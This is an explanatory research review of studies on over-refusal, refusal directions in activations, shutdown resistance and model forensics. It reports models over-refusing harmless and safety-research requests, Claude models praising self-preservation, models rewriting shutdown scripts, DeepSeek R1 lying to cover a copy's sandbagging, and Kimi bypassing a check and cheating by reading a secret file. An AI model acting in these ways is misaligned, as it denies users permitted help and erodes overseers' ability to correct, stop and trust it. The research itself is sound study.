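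The observations were sound, but text-davinci-002 had never received RLHF. OpenAI had trained it on examples written by people and on other models' answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus recalls discussing the model's odd behavior "due to RLHF" with dozens of people for months, without anyone objecting. RLHF was also a plausible explanation because reinforcement learning is known to make a model's output less varied. The error was corrected by information about how OpenAI had trained the model, which further prompting could not have revealed because it showed only what the model did.

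A later comparison, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more mode collapse in text-davinci-002 than in OpenAI's RLHF model, so RLHF is not necessary for mode collapse, although it may be enough to cause it. janus reports that OpenAI once overtrained a model with a reward for positive sentiment, and its text ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt.

The correction also affects the sycophancy dispute, because text-davinci-002 was one of the two OpenAI models that nostalgebraist found clearly sycophantic. Its sycophancy can't be a direct effect of RLHF either. An earlier model, text-davinci-001, was much less sycophantic, although OpenAI had trained it by the same general method, so evidently we can't predict much about a model's sycophancy from its training method without knowing the data.

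RLHF could still have contributed indirectly. According to a comment on janus's correction, Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the highly rated answers came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those models had received RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have copied their habits. Similarly, the open models that Yang and colleagues tested could have picked up sycophancy from conversations written by other companies' models. To check, researchers could train two copies of one base model on answers to the same questions, one on answers from a model with RLHF and the other on answers from a model without it. If the first copy became more sycophantic or less varied than the second, RLHF would be a cause even though neither copy had received it.

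## Why do models refuse, and is there one mechanism?

Chatbots that give in too easily on facts can also refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. A typical example is refusing to tell a programmer how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program.

A model may refuse a request because it reacts to alarming words such as "kill", whatever the sentence means. It may instead understand the meaning but overestimate the harm. Or it may mistake the request for a jailbreak, an attempt to manipulate a model into doing something its training discourages.

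### Alarming words or misjudged harm?

Researchers can separate the effect of words from the effect of harm by writing matched prompts, which vary one and hold the other fixed.

| Request | Alarming word | Harmful | Refused if words decide | Refused if judged harm decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a Python process? | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the model misjudges it |
| How do I stop a Python process? | No | No | No | Only if the model misjudges it |
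| How do I kill my neighbor? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How do I make sure my neighbor never wakes up? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

If a model explains how to stop a computer process but refuses to explain how to kill it, the word "kill" caused the refusal, because both questions ask for the same thing. XSTest, a widely used set of test prompts, applies this idea by mixing harmless requests that sound dangerous with truly dangerous ones. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that attributes over-refusal to this kind of reliance on particular words.

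An alarming word and an overestimate of harm could both explain the same refusal, since the first is a trigger and the second is something the model computes. For example, "kill" might cause a refusal by making the model overestimate the harm. Editing prompts can't settle whether this happens, so researchers also have to examine activations.

The trigger for a refusal can be longer than a single word. *SafeConstellations*, by Maskey, Yadav and colleagues, reports that models refuse harmless tasks such as translation or sentiment analysis when the text they are given contains harmful content. *Low-Resource Safety Failures* offers some evidence that part of the cause is models misjudging harm.

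*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) used an intervention that made three models refuse more harmful prompts. The models also began to refuse some harmless prompts, which lay closer to the boundary between harmful and harmless than the harmless prompts they still answered. However, refusals produced by an intervention may differ from ordinary ones.

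*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the classic sets of over-refusal prompts as close to saturated, meaning that current models rarely refuse them. On a harder set, OR-Bench-Hard, Claude Opus 5 seemed to refuse 23.6% of prompts. But a separate classifier that screens requests for the provider had blocked 17.4% of prompts, nearly three quarters of the apparent refusals, and the model itself wrote refusals to only 6.2%.

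The models' own refusals seem to depend on the prompt much more than on chance. The same study took harmless prompts that a model had refused and sampled four more replies to each. Opus 5 gave a mixture of refusals and answers to only 30 of 354 prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol to 9 of 568. If each reply had a 50% chance of being a refusal, about 88% of the prompts would get a mixture.

### What is a direction?

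At each position in a text, a model's activations are a list of thousands of numbers, which you can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular way of changing all the numbers together. The steering vectors described earlier are directions, and researchers often compute them by subtracting one average activation from another.

Suppose a model had only two activations, and a researcher wanted a direction for formality. The activations average (2, 1) on casual messages and (6, 4) on formal ones. Subtracting the averages gives the direction (4, 3), which has a length of 5. To find how far a new message lies along it, she multiplies the matching numbers, adds the results and divides by the length. For a message with activations (5, 2):

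score = (5 × 4 + 2 × 3) / 5 = 5.2

The casual average scores 2.2 and the formal average 7.2, so this message, at 5.2, is slightly closer to formal. A message at (2, 6) gets the same score with quite different activations. A score along a single direction leaves out all differences at right angles to it, and the model may use some of them.

A direction mediates a behavior if changing the score along it changes the behavior. For example, a direction mediates formality if the model writes more formally when a researcher raises the score and stops doing so when she holds the score down.

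### The single-direction claim

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found a direction that mediated refusal, based on the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Strengthening this direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, replied that yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful" instead of listing its benefits. Suppressing the direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests and had little effect on most tests of ability. The researchers called the direction "both necessary and sufficient for refusal".

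Those results don't show that the direction is the only mechanism. Suppose a model refuses whenever two internal signals, a and b, add up to more than 10. Harmful requests produce a = 7 and b = 6, and harmless requests produce a = 1 and b = 1.

| Request and change | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no change | 13 | Refuses |
| Harmful, a set to 0 | 6 | Answers |
| Harmful, b set to 0 | 7 | Answers |
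| Harmless, a raised by 9 | 11 | Refuses |
| Harmless, b raised by 9 | 11 | Refuses |

An investigator who found only signal a could correctly report that these refusals depend on it and that raising it is enough to cause a refusal. The same is true of signal b, so a signal can pass both tests without being the only one that matters.

It was also unclear what the direction represented. Harmful and harmless requests differ in how dangerous they are, what words they use and whether the model refuses them, so a difference of averages can contain all three. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", and described their work as more of an existence proof than a careful study of how to extract the direction.

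### Several directions

Wollschläger and colleagues had a program search for directions that changed refusals but affected little else, instead of relying on averages. In the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions. Moving along any of these, or along a mixture of them, changed refusals, though less reliably in the larger sets.

Perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism. Changing the score along one doesn't change the score along the other at that point, but it can do so in later layers, which compute new activations from all the earlier ones. When Wollschläger and colleagues suppressed one of two perpendicular directions, the other became weaker in later layers, so they looked for directions that barely affected each other in any layer. They found several that still influenced refusals more than random directions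 did. In Gemma 2 2B, changing several of these together had a larger effect than changing one, so they were probably not copies of each other.

A search like this may find directions that affect replies when researchers manipulate them but play no part in ordinary replies. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that specially constructed text could change the strength of one of their directions, but this doesn't show that ordinary requests do. They also acknowledge that they optimized all the directions for the same target replies, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

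### Refusing a request that the model represents as harmless

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by including a model's errors, where it answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. They compared its activations on those requests with its activations on harmful requests it refused and harmless requests it answered, both at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the reply.

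| Request | Activations at the end of the request resemble | Activations just before the reply resemble |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, but the model refused | Harmless requests it answered | Harmful requests it refused |
| Harmful, but the model answered | Harmful requests it refused | Harmless requests it answered |

At the end of the request, the activations mainly reflected whether it was harmful, and just before the reply, whether the model would refuse. The models tended to represent over-refused requests as harmless, which is evidence that misjudged harm doesn't explain every over-refusal. This is compatible with the finding about boundaries, because a request can be on the harmless side of a boundary and still be close to it.

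Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two representations have different effects. They added a question to harmless requests and told the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which they take as evidence that the model's judgment of harm had not changed.

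The change to "Certainly" is good evidence, because a direction that only encouraged refusals should not have produced it. The unchanged "No" is much weaker evidence, because "No" is a typical word of refusal and steering toward refusal might have encouraged it whatever the model judged. A reader commenting on the researchers' post, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer. The researchers agreed that their refusal direction might work in a shallow way, by eliciting words associated with refusal. Asking whether the request is safe would be a useful control, because "No" would then mean that it is harmful. If steering toward refusal still left the model's judgment intact, the model should answer "Certainly".

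### What the 2026 studies changed

People also use "refusal" for replies that have nothing to do with danger, such as when a model declines because a question lacks necessary information or because it can't do the task. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, two of these directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean they were identical. Some of the difference may be noise, since each average came from only 32 prompts, but refusals made for similar reasons also had more similar directions.

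Steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often models refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests increased together, and the choice of direction mainly changed how models worded the refusal. A ceiling effect could explain part of this similarity, because models refused nearly everything at the reported steering strengths.

Suppressing a direction was more informative. Suppressing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities, so those refusals don't depend entirely on that direction. Joad and colleagues also examined smaller features within the activations and found a core set shared by many kinds of refusal, and others specific to particular kinds.

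*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines what information refusals depend on and when the mechanism appears. The study compared copies of OLMo 3 7B from different stages of training. The model's representation of moral content formed in pretraining and largely survived post-training. But the direction that separated refusals from other replies in the finished model had a similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the base model. This was low, though about twice what a matched random comparison would produce, so post-training built most of the refusal mechanism from a weak beginning.

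The researchers also swapped parts of OLMo's activations between 42 matched pairs of requests. Swapping the part that represented harm affected refusals. Swapping a wider range of moral content changed the model's moral judgments more but had little further effect on its refusals. About three quarters of what drove refusals lay outside moral content. Less thorough tests on the other models gave different results. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals seemed to depend on broad moral content, Qwen's results were unclear, and the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B could change its decision in either direction.

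The 2024 experiments supported the claim that changing one direction is sufficient to change refusals of harmful requests. They did not show that this was the only mechanism, and for refusals in general it isn't. Researchers similarly treated flattery and factual deference as one behavior until they altered each separately. The number of mechanisms is harder to determine because it depends on how independent two directions must be to count as two.

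### Why did Claude refuse safety research?

Some refusals seemed to reveal a motive. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research if an AI company used them as research assistants. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute. The researchers found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help. Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and they saw no similar refusals from GPT-5.

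The projects included making AI models less inclined to preserve themselves and less likely to report suspected wrongdoing. In some refusals, the Claude models wrote that self-preservation can be valid and worth keeping. That suggested they were refusing out of self-interest, especially when the research would change the model doing the work.

Souly and colleagues tested whether models refuse out of self-interest by changing the subject of the research to a different model. Overall, refusals were about as common as before. The purpose of the research mattered much more, and the models refused fewer projects with ordinary aims, such as improving math performance. These results count against narrow self-interest. But a model would still refuse both versions if it objected to reducing any AI's autonomy, and it might do so if it saw the other model as its replacement.

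Some refusals looked more like hesitation about harm than a settled aim. Opus 4.5 refused less when it could reason first, and in its reasoning it sometimes planned to refuse, then concluded that it was overthinking. When the models worked without a user, they occasionally reconsidered whether the task was harmful and complied after two or three automatic reminders.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 offers another explanation for the refusals, which Anthropic reproduced with short coding requests. The models seemed to give too much weight to wording that is common in jailbreaks, such as a long explanation of why the request is legitimate. Rewording the request often avoided the refusal. Opus 4.6 refused 14% of the test requests, compared with about 60% for the Claude 4.5 models.

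Anthropic also examined Opus 4.6's activations as it refused to help disguise test prompts so that another model wouldn't recognize them as tests. Features related to harmful and deceptive requests were already active while the model was processing the user's message. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, also described a harmful request. In its reply, Opus 4.6 objected that the work would undermine safety evaluations, although the purpose was to improve them. Anthropic checked whether the model had given this strange reason to hide its real one, and found no additional signs of concealment or false excuses.

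This is fairly good evidence that Opus 4.6 represented that request as harmful, but weaker evidence about the refusals UK AISI had found, because it comes from a later model and one published example. The company also recorded the features without changing them to see whether the refusal would disappear. The features fit the explanation that the model misjudged the harm better than the explanation that it suspected a jailbreak, since a model can regard even a sincere request as harmful. But a model that objected to the research on principle might represent the request as harmful too.

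The British tests provide some evidence against the jailbreak explanation. Opus 4.5's responses occasionally raised the possibility of a social engineering attack, an attempt to manipulate the model, but rarely with certainty. The model could still have reacted to suspicious wording without mentioning any suspicion. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help a researcher alter transcripts, then agreed after the researcher added a file explaining why the work was important. If long justifications caused the refusals, that file should have made Sonnet 4.5 more likely to refuse. Opus 4.5, however, refused even with the file.

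*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating AI incidents, lists the refusals among ten alarming behaviors with benign explanations. It rightly says only that the model "may be" interpreting the setting as a jailbreak attempt. Researchers could test this explanation by writing requests for both sensitive and ordinary research, each with and without a long justification. If the wording causes the refusals, removing the justification should reduce them for both kinds of research. If the research itself causes them, the models should keep refusing the sensitive projects even without the justification.

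In an April 2026 follow-up, UK AISI found refusal rates close to zero for Claude Mythos Preview and a pre-release version of Opus 4.7, though every model it tested sometimes completed only part of a task. The original explanation is therefore easiest to test on the older models, which still refuse.

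## Did models resist shutdown to survive, or misread the task?

Self-preservation was one possible explanation for Claude's refusals, and it seems more compelling when a model disables the program about to turn it off. Palisade Research, which studies the risk of people losing control of AI, reported this behavior in May 2025.

Palisade gave each model a series of simple math problems on a computer that the model operated by typing commands. One command fetched the next problem, and the model had to submit all its answers at the end. Partway through, the model received a warning that running that command again would shut down the computer. It could run the command anyway and leave the task unfinished, or it could interfere with the shutdown, for example by rewriting the shutdown script, and continue with the problems.

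According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's codex-mini in 30, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, Gemini and Claude always complied, but three OpenAI models still sometimes interfered.

Critics replied that the instructions conflicted, since a model that shuts down can't finish its problems. Palisade then tried stronger wordings, listed in its July 2025 post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. In one, it addressed the conflict by telling the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". Codex-mini still interfered in 47% of runs with that instruction.

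*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) extended the experiment to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Ukranews reports that eight of the models interfered with shutdown at least once in 1,000 runs when given no instruction about it, and six did so despite an instruction to allow it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, interfered in 88% to 95% of runs without an instruction. An instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but xAI's Grok 4 needed stronger wording.

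| Instruction in the user's message | Runs in which Grok 4 interfered |
|---|---|
| None about shutdown | 93% |
| Allow the shutdown | 72% |
| Allow it even if this interrupts the task | 67% |
| Allow it, with priority over any other instruction | 2% |

### What Gemini wrote in its reasoning

OpenAI hides o3's chain of thought from outsiders, so Palisade could not read its reasoning for interfering with the shutdown. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda rebuilt the setting with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning they could read, and ran it 1,000 times under each of several conditions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next step after the warning was to use the command that triggered the shutdown.

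| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, and the model should keep using the command | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No priority wording, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

In the second condition, whenever Gemini failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. Without the instruction, the figure was 33%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the model was unsure which of two instructions took priority, and sometimes mistook the warning for a puzzle.

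Palisade's researchers don't report how often Gemini had the same suspicion in runs where it complied. If it was just as common there, it probably didn't cause the noncompliance. They found that using harder math problems made almost no difference to how often models interfered with the shutdown. If very easy problems had made the models suspect that the shutdown was the real puzzle, harder ones should have reduced the interference.

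The third condition changed the instruction in two ways, stating that shutdown took priority and explaining how to comply. Google DeepMind's team added the explanation after noticing that Gemini sometimes stopped issuing commands, apparently as a way of accepting shutdown. Some of the earlier noncompliance was therefore an attempt to comply. Testing each change separately would show how much each contributed.

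The same instruction ended the behavior in o3 and o4-mini, with no cases in 500 runs of each model. If either model still resisted shutdown 2% of the time, the chance of seeing no cases in 500 runs would be about 1 in 24,000.

The final condition in the table, where models had already submitted their answers, is the best test of a survival drive. A model that wanted to keep running for its own sake would still have a reason to resist, but Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all shut down every time. However, a model that resists only to finish its work should also shut down at that point, whether or not it had misread the task.

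Rajamanoharan and Nanda say the setting has too many confounds to provide compelling evidence of self-preservation, but they don't claim to have ruled it out. They say both their results and Palisade's are compatible with a mild preference for self-preservation. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026) also lists conflicting directives among the confounds that can make an artifact look like a motive.

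To raise the stakes, Palisade told the models that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again if it shut down. Every model tested then interfered with shutdown substantially more often. In Google DeepMind's version, the threat of replacement had no effect, but the instructions had already reduced noncompliance to zero. A mild preference could influence a model that is undecided between two instructions but be too weak to overcome a clear one.

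| Theory | Shutdown has clear priority | Shutdown comes after the task | Threat of never running again, priority less clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong survival drive | Resists | Resists | Resists more |
| Mild preference for survival | Complies | Probably complies | Resists more |
| Drive to finish the task | Complies | Complies | No change |
| Observed | Complied | Complied | Resisted more |

The last column seems to favor a mild preference, but Palisade doubts that the models believed the threat. A model that takes the situation for fiction may play the part of an AI in danger. Researchers could test this by making an equally dramatic threat that has nothing to do with the model, such as the loss of the only copy of someone's photographs. If interference rose as much as it did with the threat to the model, drama would explain the behavior better than a wish to survive.

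A reader commenting on Palisade's post suggested that a drive to finish the task might come from reinforcement learning, which rewards models for completing tasks with checkable answers. Models may therefore act as if a hidden grader were waiting for the math results. The reader rewrote the instructions so that, once the warning arrived, the shutdown would earn the points. Under these instructions, adding a threat that the model would never run again made no appreciable difference. This fits the theory, but the reader had tried many versions of the prompt and had used two of the tested models to guide the wording.

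### Overriding a behavior without explaining it

Another reader, commenting on Google DeepMind's post, objected that an instruction can override a behavior without revealing what caused it. On this view, the models recognized that a shutdown would keep them from finishing the task and acted on that reasoning until a clear instruction outweighed it. The ambiguity explanation also predicts that a clear instruction will end the behavior, so that result can't decide between the two.

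The objection draws on an older argument called instrumental convergence. An AI can achieve almost any goal more reliably if it keeps running, so AIs with very different goals might all avoid shutdown without valuing survival for its own sake. Resisting shutdown to finish some math problems is a small example of the reasoning that worries people who make this argument. The reader expected such reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, and doubted that developers could write an instruction against every harmful form of it.

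Nanda replied by distinguishing narrow from general self-preservation. In the narrow kind, the model avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt a task given in the prompt. In the general kind, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself across contexts. Nanda argued that instruction following and narrow self-preservation can explain all the results, so the experiment provides no further evidence of the general kind.

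They mostly agreed about what had happened in the experiment. Both thought the models could have avoided shutdown because it would stop them from finishing the task, and neither thought a separate survival drive was needed to explain it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade, also attributes the behavior to a drive to complete tasks. The idea of a "survival drive" was more prominent in press coverage, including the headline of Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*.

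The disagreement was mainly about how much narrow self-preservation matters. Nanda was less worried about goals that come from the prompt, because a developer could add a rule that overrides them. The objector thought an AI that concludes in every session that avoiding shutdown is useful would be about as dangerous as one with a lasting goal.

Part of that disagreement is factual, because it depends on whether such rules will keep working in more capable models and unfamiliar situations. Rajamanoharan and Nanda wrote their instruction after seeing how Gemini failed in this setting. A better test would be to write one general rule in advance and try it unchanged in many new settings. Neither side expected that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would be enough.

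### Where do the results conflict?

Some published rates seem to conflict because they measure different things. Palisade first reported that Gemini interfered in 9% of runs, while Google DeepMind found that it failed to comply in 93%. Palisade counted only successful interference with the shutdown, but Google DeepMind also counted actions such as reading a file or submitting answers early.

Grok 4's results also seem to conflict. In Thorstad's account, the strongest wording reduced its interference to 2%, but Live Science reports that stricter instructions raised it from 93% to 97%. The results probably differ because of where the instruction appeared. Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message, and Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt.

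That finding is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the ambiguity explanation. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, and developers normally put theirs in the system prompt. If the models were unsure which instruction took priority, moving the shutdown instruction there should have made them more likely to obey it. But the user's message comes later and contains the task, so the models may have given more weight to what they read last. Researchers could check this by moving an unrelated instruction, such as one about formatting, between the system prompt and the user's message. If models also obeyed that instruction less often in the system prompt, the effect would not be specific to shutdown.

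When Palisade put an instruction in the system prompt to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished, OpenAI's o4-mini still interfered in 23.4% of runs. This result also weakens Thorstad's argument that the problem lies largely with Grok 4.

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a participant's one-week replication of that result. Using Palisade's code, the participant found that o4-mini interfered in about 15% of 100 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 22%. With prompts modeled on Google DeepMind's, o4-mini never interfered in another 100 runs. If the true rate were still 15%, the chance of seeing no interference in 100 runs would be about 1 in 11 million. But if the rate had only fallen to 2%, the chance would be about 13%, so the test could have missed a small remaining rate.

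The replication shows that Google DeepMind's wording also works in Palisade's environment and under Palisade's way of counting. Google DeepMind had tried Palisade's prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than its own. So the two teams' measurements are compatible, and the wording explains most of the difference between them. The teams disagree about whether Palisade's instructions were already clear. Most people would probably understand "even if you have not completed the task", and some of the models could repeat their instruction afterward and report that they had done the opposite. That counts against the idea that they had missed the instruction, although a model's account of its own behavior is often unreliable. Nobody seems to have published a test of Google DeepMind's wording on Grok 4, the model that resisted shutdown most.

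### Do later models stop when asked?

In February 2026, Palisade Research reported that a model controlling a robot resisted shutdown. In simulated trials, the model resisted less often when it was instructed to allow the shutdown, but it still sometimes did. That April, Fortune (2026) covered a study in which models disabled shutdown to protect other AI models. A drive for the model's own survival would not explain that behavior. An unfinished task might explain it, depending on what the prompts asked for.

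*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models in more ordinary settings. The researchers inserted a request to stop into records of AI agents working on software tasks and observed what each model did next. In the main experiment of 63,000 trials, a model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from a trusted operator. In earlier trials, the same requests arrived as plain text without a signature. They also planted stop requests in files and other data that the agents read, where the right response was to ignore them.

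The table gives the results for one set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Didn't stop, no signature to check | Didn't stop, signature available | Wrongly stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% | 5 of 32 |
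| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.1% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 0.3% | 12 of 32 |

Doubt about who was asking fits Fable 5's results better than determination to finish the task. The model often ignored requests it couldn't verify, including nearly all the planted ones, but it always stopped when it could check the signature. Gemini 3.1 Pro's low rate of noncompliance is less reassuring because the model also stopped for most of the planted requests.

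However, besides the signature, the main experiment also gave the models explicit instructions for handling a shutdown, including a specific reply that meant "stop". When the models called a request suspicious, they had rarely used the signature check, so the clearer procedure may account for some of the improvement.

Doubts about authority can't explain every case either. When Biyani and colleagues used recorded sessions from real developers, models failed to stop in 1.4% of trials, and about 61% of those failures came after the signature check had confirmed the request. In 18.5% of the failures, the model agreed to stop without asking for more time but chose the action for postponing the shutdown, which looks like a slip. In another case, Kimi K3 was asked to stop because it had used 95% of its token budget. It misread the purpose of the request and wrote that it needed to "quickly apply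 the fix before running out of budget".

In other replies, the models put the task first. On another set of tasks, SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's failure rate rose from 1.6% when the request came near the start of the record to 6.1% when it came near the end. Across the models, claims that the work was nearly finished also became more common toward the end. A drive to finish would produce this pattern, but it is not obvious why a drive to survive would.

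These tests measure whether a model ignores a request, not whether it disables a shutdown mechanism, so Grok 4.6's low rates don't show that it wouldn't disable Palisade's script. The tests also cover only goals that the prompt supplies. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly concludes that two other studies, one of which used blackmail scenarios, can't yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler behavior triggered by the design of the scenario.

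Biyani and colleagues suggest running their tests on models trained to have a bad goal. If such a model resisted shutdown when its prompt gave it no task to finish, researchers would know that the tests can detect general self-preservation. Finding no resistance in ordinary models would be much stronger evidence that they lack it.

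## How can investigators tell a bad motive from a mistake?

A model that ignores a request to stop does the same damage whether it misread the request or defied it, but the remedies differ. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of an AI agent that deletes the code that monitors it. If the agent was confused, perhaps while trying to speed up the program, a simple filter that asks a person to approve deletions should prevent a repeat. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it would probably find a way around the filter, and the company would need stronger, more expensive protection.

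The essay calls a harmful act a mistake if the model did not realize it was doing harm, and misalignment if the model knew it was going against the user's or developer's intent. These definitions depend on what the model knew, not on how much harm it did or whether its motive was selfish. A model that knowingly disobeys its user to expose a crime is misaligned in this sense, even if many people would approve. Researchers use the terms "model forensics" and "model incrimination" for the work of telling mistakes from misalignment.

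### Reading first, then testing

In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues start by reading many chains of thought for ideas about what drives a behavior. They then make counterfactual edits for which those ideas predict different results, and check the answer with other methods. Because the written reasoning may not reflect the real cause, they use it mainly as a source of hypotheses, though they also grade it for supporting evidence. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper from the same line of work, relies on agreement between independent experiments because nobody knows the true answer.

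In one experiment, DeepSeek R1 took a very easy math test and found a note apparently written by an earlier copy of itself. The copy had swapped in easy questions so that evaluators couldn't assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 falsely answered no in 46.9% of runs.

The obvious motive for R1's false answers would be an ethical objection to weapons, but its reasoning also contained remarks such as "We are the same model", followed by the conclusion that it should act consistently with the earlier copy. When the researchers edited the note to say that a whistleblowing employee had done the tampering, false answers fell to 7.4%, even though the scenario still involved weapons. R1 might have trusted its own note more, but it expressed doubts about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%).

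The researchers also had R1 rewrite any sentence about the earlier copy while it was reasoning, which cut false answers to 33.0%. The evidence so far suggests a wish to be consistent, though most of the false answers remained after the rewriting. Deleting a line in which the copy expressed hope that its reader would understand also made false answers much rarer, so R1 may partly have been responding to an appeal.

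### Was Kimi K2 Thinking avoiding work?

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case in which Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, seemed lazy. Its task was to add an automatic check for one kind of programming error to a software library, and then save a small file to the project. The library already contained many such errors, so the new check blocked the file. Kimi could fix all the errors, or it could violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, and its reasoning included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

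The investigators derived a prediction from each of three explanations.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi avoids effort | Fewer errors to fix lead to fewer workarounds | Workarounds declined smoothly |
| Kimi thinks it shouldn't fix the errors | Asked about the situation in the third person, it sometimes advises leaving them | It never did |
| Kimi knows the user would object | After a workaround, it more often chooses a narrow review that would miss it | It never did |

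The decline in workarounds fits laziness, but it would also occur if Kimi were more likely to get stuck when there were more errors. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing a long list of trivial errors with a short list of hard ones. A model that avoids effort should use more workarounds on the long list, while a model that lacks the skill should use more on the short one.

The third-person answers show that Kimi could identify the right course of action, but they don't show that it did so during the task. In another experiment with the same model, Singh and colleagues found a large gap between its first-person and third-person answers. Kimi had to find a secret number using hints that were wrong 30% of the time, and in 76.8% of runs it cheated by opening the file that contained the number. It called this legitimate about 80% of the time when asked afterward about its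 own conduct, but never when asked about the same conduct in the third person.

It is harder to establish whether Kimi thought it was defying the user. The investigators let it choose how broadly a reviewer would look at its work, expecting a model with something to hide to choose a narrow review. Kimi showed no such pattern, but that doesn't rule out knowing disobedience. It may have recognized the test, misunderstood the options, or been willing to cut a corner but not to hide it. Suppose the test would expose a knowingly disobedient model only 30% of the time. It would then find nothing 70% of the time if Kimi had knowingly disobeyed, and almost always if it hadn't, so finding nothing would only lower the odds of knowing disobedience from, say, 1:4 to about 1:6.

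Investigators could check how much the test can detect by giving the same choice to a model trained to hide its shortcuts. If that model regularly chose the narrow review, the fact that Kimi didn't would be much stronger evidence against a bad motive. Kimi also claimed in its reasoning that its approach was more proper than the user's, which suggests it knew it was departing from the request, though it may have expected the user to approve. The essay concludes that the laziness was real and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, but adds that this could easily be wrong.

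### Why did Kimi K2.5 warn the investors?

Singh and colleagues also studied a behavior with several causes. They asked a later model, Kimi K2.5, to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The company's files included a legal review, which revealed that its main client, a security agency in Myanmar, used the product to track ethnic minorities. In 65% of runs, Kimi disclosed this in the email to investors.

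| Change to the files or prompt | Runs in which Kimi disclosed the problem |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Surveillance replaced with unremarkable content | 0% |
| Product tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| No statement that the work is automated and rarely reviewed | 51% |
| Review says investors face no risk | 54% |
| Review says the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Client is in Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |
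| Several factors removed together | about 3% |

Removing the ethical content reduced disclosures more than removing any other single motive the researchers tested, but more than half remained. Disclosures nearly stopped only when the researchers removed several motives together, so no single motive accounted for the behavior.

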